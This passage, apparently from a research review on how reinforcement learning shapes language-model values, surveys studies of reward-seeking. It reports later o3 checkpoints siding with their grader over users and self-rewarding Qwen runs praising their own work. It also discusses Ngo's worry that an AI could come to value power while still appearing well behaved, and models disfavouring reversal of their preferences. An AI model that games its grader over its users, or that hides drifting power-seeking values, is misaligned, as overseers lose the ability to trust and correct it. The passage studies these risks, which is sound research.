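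If one way of solving tasks has a constant advantage, the starting point eventually stops mattering, but the advantage may grow with use. *Physics of RL* presents a toy model of reward-seeking, meaning explicit reasoning about what will earn reward. In it, each way of solving a task improves faster the more it is used, so a small initial lead can become permanent. Geodesic, a research group, describes similar "rich-get-richer" dynamics in its own toy model. The toy model in *Physics of RL* also predicts that more varied training favours reward-seeking, provided that reasoning about reward gives an advantage on average and carries over between tasks at least as well as local tricks do. This toy model trains on all tasks at once. According to the post, a curriculum of increasingly difficult tasks seems to lead to qualitatively the same conclusions, but it gives no details.

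Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, aims to make such arguments quantitative. Its Trait Selection Decomposition formally describes which training pressures make a trait more common, and the researchers have tested it on real training pipelines.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), by researchers at Apollo and OpenAI, tested for reward-seeking in four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, taken from successive points in one reinforcement learning run without safety training. The researchers used invented documents to teach each version that its grader wanted one thing and that another authority, such as its users, wanted something else. The later versions sided more with the grader. This design partly separates changes in knowledge from changes in dispositions, because it alters a specific belief and records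 how behaviour responds. The result may not be general, since a replication, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), found no such effect in the open model Olmo 3.

Chance can also determine which persona a model develops. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) let copies of a small model, Qwen3.5-2B, choose the reward for their own answers, from 0 to 9. All 60 runs started from the same model and used 2,400 prompts in the same order, but they ended with very different personas. Some claimed human-like feelings, some professed love for the universe, and some praised their own work as "a full Band 10/10". Half of the runs worded the request for a reward differently, but runs with the same wording also diverged.

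This resembles Pólya's urn more than order dependence, because the prompts came in a fixed order but the model happened to generate, and then reward, different answers in different runs. It is also an extreme case of a learner influencing its own standard, and unriggable learning rules out such influence on average. Zhong calls the experiment a toy project, and a model with an independent grader would presumably vary less between runs.

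None of these experiments trains the same model on the same data in two different orders and compares the values it expresses at the end. Doing so would test for path dependence and take fairly little compute. Researchers would need several runs of each order, since Zhong's results show that runs can diverge by chance alone.

### Would more knowledge reorganise a model's values?

In *Value systematization*, Richard Ngo offers a hypothesis about how knowledge and values might interact. An agent systematizes its values when it learns to represent them as special cases of simpler and broader ones. Utilitarians, for example, start with ordinary moral intuitions and come to see many of them as instances of a concern for welfare. Ngo thinks two pressures govern the process, simplicity and conservatism, which favours keeping existing values. These resemble the systematicity and faithfulness terms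 in the simulations of reflective equilibrium.

A value is simple for an agent if it is easy to state in the concepts the agent already uses to predict the world. Learning a concept that unites several values could therefore reorganise them without contradicting any. Ngo worries that an AI which values curiosity, access to tools and stockpiling resources might come to value "gaining power over the world". The shift could be hard to detect, because the AI might keep behaving well while coming to value good behaviour as a means to an end instead of for its own sake.

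Some forces work in the other direction. Training usually changes a network's weights slowly, which Ngo counts as a source of conservatism. Mazeika and colleagues also found that larger models gave lower utility to futures in which their strong preferences had reversed, though this finding concerns the models' answers, not whether they would resist such a reversal. Values can also become narrower. An AI that values resources may end up valuing only money if money is the only resource in its training environment.

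Emergent misalignment is poor evidence for the hypothesis. A model that turns malicious after learning to write insecure code seems to have replaced its old values rather than found a broader value that includes them as special cases.

A direct test would have to teach a model a concept without rewarding the model for using it. Researchers could first train a model to favour protecting three fictional animals over others, then train it on purely factual documents which state that these three animals and a fourth can feel pain and the others cannot. If the model began to favour the fourth animal, and a control model trained on documents about the animals' habitats did not, the new concept would have reorganised the model's preferences. Testing copies saved during the document training, with questions in several formats, would show whether the preference for the fourth animal grew gradually.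 Training some models on the documents first would show whether the order mattered.
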